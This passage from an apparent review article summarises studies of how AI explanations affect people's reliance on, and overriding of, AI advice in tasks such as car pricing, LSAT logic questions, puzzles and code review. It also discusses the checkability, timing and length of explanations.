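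After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks were relevant to the task, though they didn't check more often. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the difference could easily be due to who they happened to be.

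### Better judgement or only more agreement

None of these studies isolates the effect of a written explanation on overriding. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In it, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made people follow the advice more, whether or not it was right. Their decisions still became more accurate overall, presumably because most of the advice was right.

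Other reassuring information had a similar effect. Participants followed the AI's advice more when they were shown that its separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details agreed, although in this experiment agreement didn't make the advice any more likely to be right. Showing them that the two assessments conflicted didn't change their decisions.

Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues on factual questions, explanations made people less accurate when the model was wrong.

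Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the other side in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave people an AI's answers to logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to visual pattern-completion puzzles. The AI was right 60% of the time on both tasks, and 20 participants received each form of support.

| Task and support | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
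|---|---|---|
| Logic: AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic: with the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic: with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Logic: with the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Puzzles: with the AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles: with the AI's probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |

On the logic questions, the AI's explanations helped people both to follow and to override it. Explanations were the only kind of support that made people more accurate than the AI alone, with their overall accuracy reaching 72.5%. People also corrected 16 more errors out of 80. It is unclear whether this improvement is statistically significant by itself, because the paper prints identical test statistics for corrected errors and overall accuracy.

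On the puzzles, people with explanations corrected the fewest errors, though the differences were not significant. In a separate study, 27 people solved such puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Also seeing its explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

Explanations may help mainly when readers can check them on the spot, which would account for these results. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text and notice one that doesn't follow. A sentence about rotating shapes is harder to compare with a picture, and readers can't check supporting details about an obscure fact without looking them up. This is a guess, since Cohen and colleagues did not vary checkability separately and the tasks differed in other ways.

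### Checkability, timing and length

Checkability has the best support of the three features. Kim and colleagues also tested answers with sources. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), they found that verifiable sources reduced overreliance when the model was wrong and supported reliance when it was right. In *Show me the evidence*, a 2026 study of fact-checking, trust in the AI tended to be higher among people who made more use of its explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence. Looking at evidence may make people more critical, or critical people may be more likely to look at it.

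However, access to evidence isn't enough, since the programmers who missed the refund error had all the code in front of them. An explanation would have been more useful if it had named a test that could prove it wrong, such as "A charge followed by an equal refund should leave a balance of zero." Readers then also wouldn't have to spot false statements by reading alone, which people did poorly with the rescue agents.

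The best time for an explanation seems to be when the agent has chosen a specific action but can still easily change it. The itinerary for Japan was easier to judge than the plan to choose one. With fast-moving agents such as cars, there may be no time to read anything, so people need to learn the agent's weak spots beforehand. Timing could also depend on the reader. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when a person's trust is low, to reduce needless overrides without encouraging someone who already trusts the agent too much.

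No experiment covered here varied only the length of the explanation. Developers skip long reasoning text, and some of He and colleagues' participants found even the plans too detailed, so a long explanation may go unread. Shortening an explanation helps only if it keeps what the user has to check. PISTA's approach is promising because it does this by showing one formula instead of the hundreds of cells it fills.

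The message "Waiting because the lift is out of order" would be useful to the nurse if it appeared as soon as the robot stopped. She could look at the lift, and if its doors were opening and closing normally, she would know to take over.
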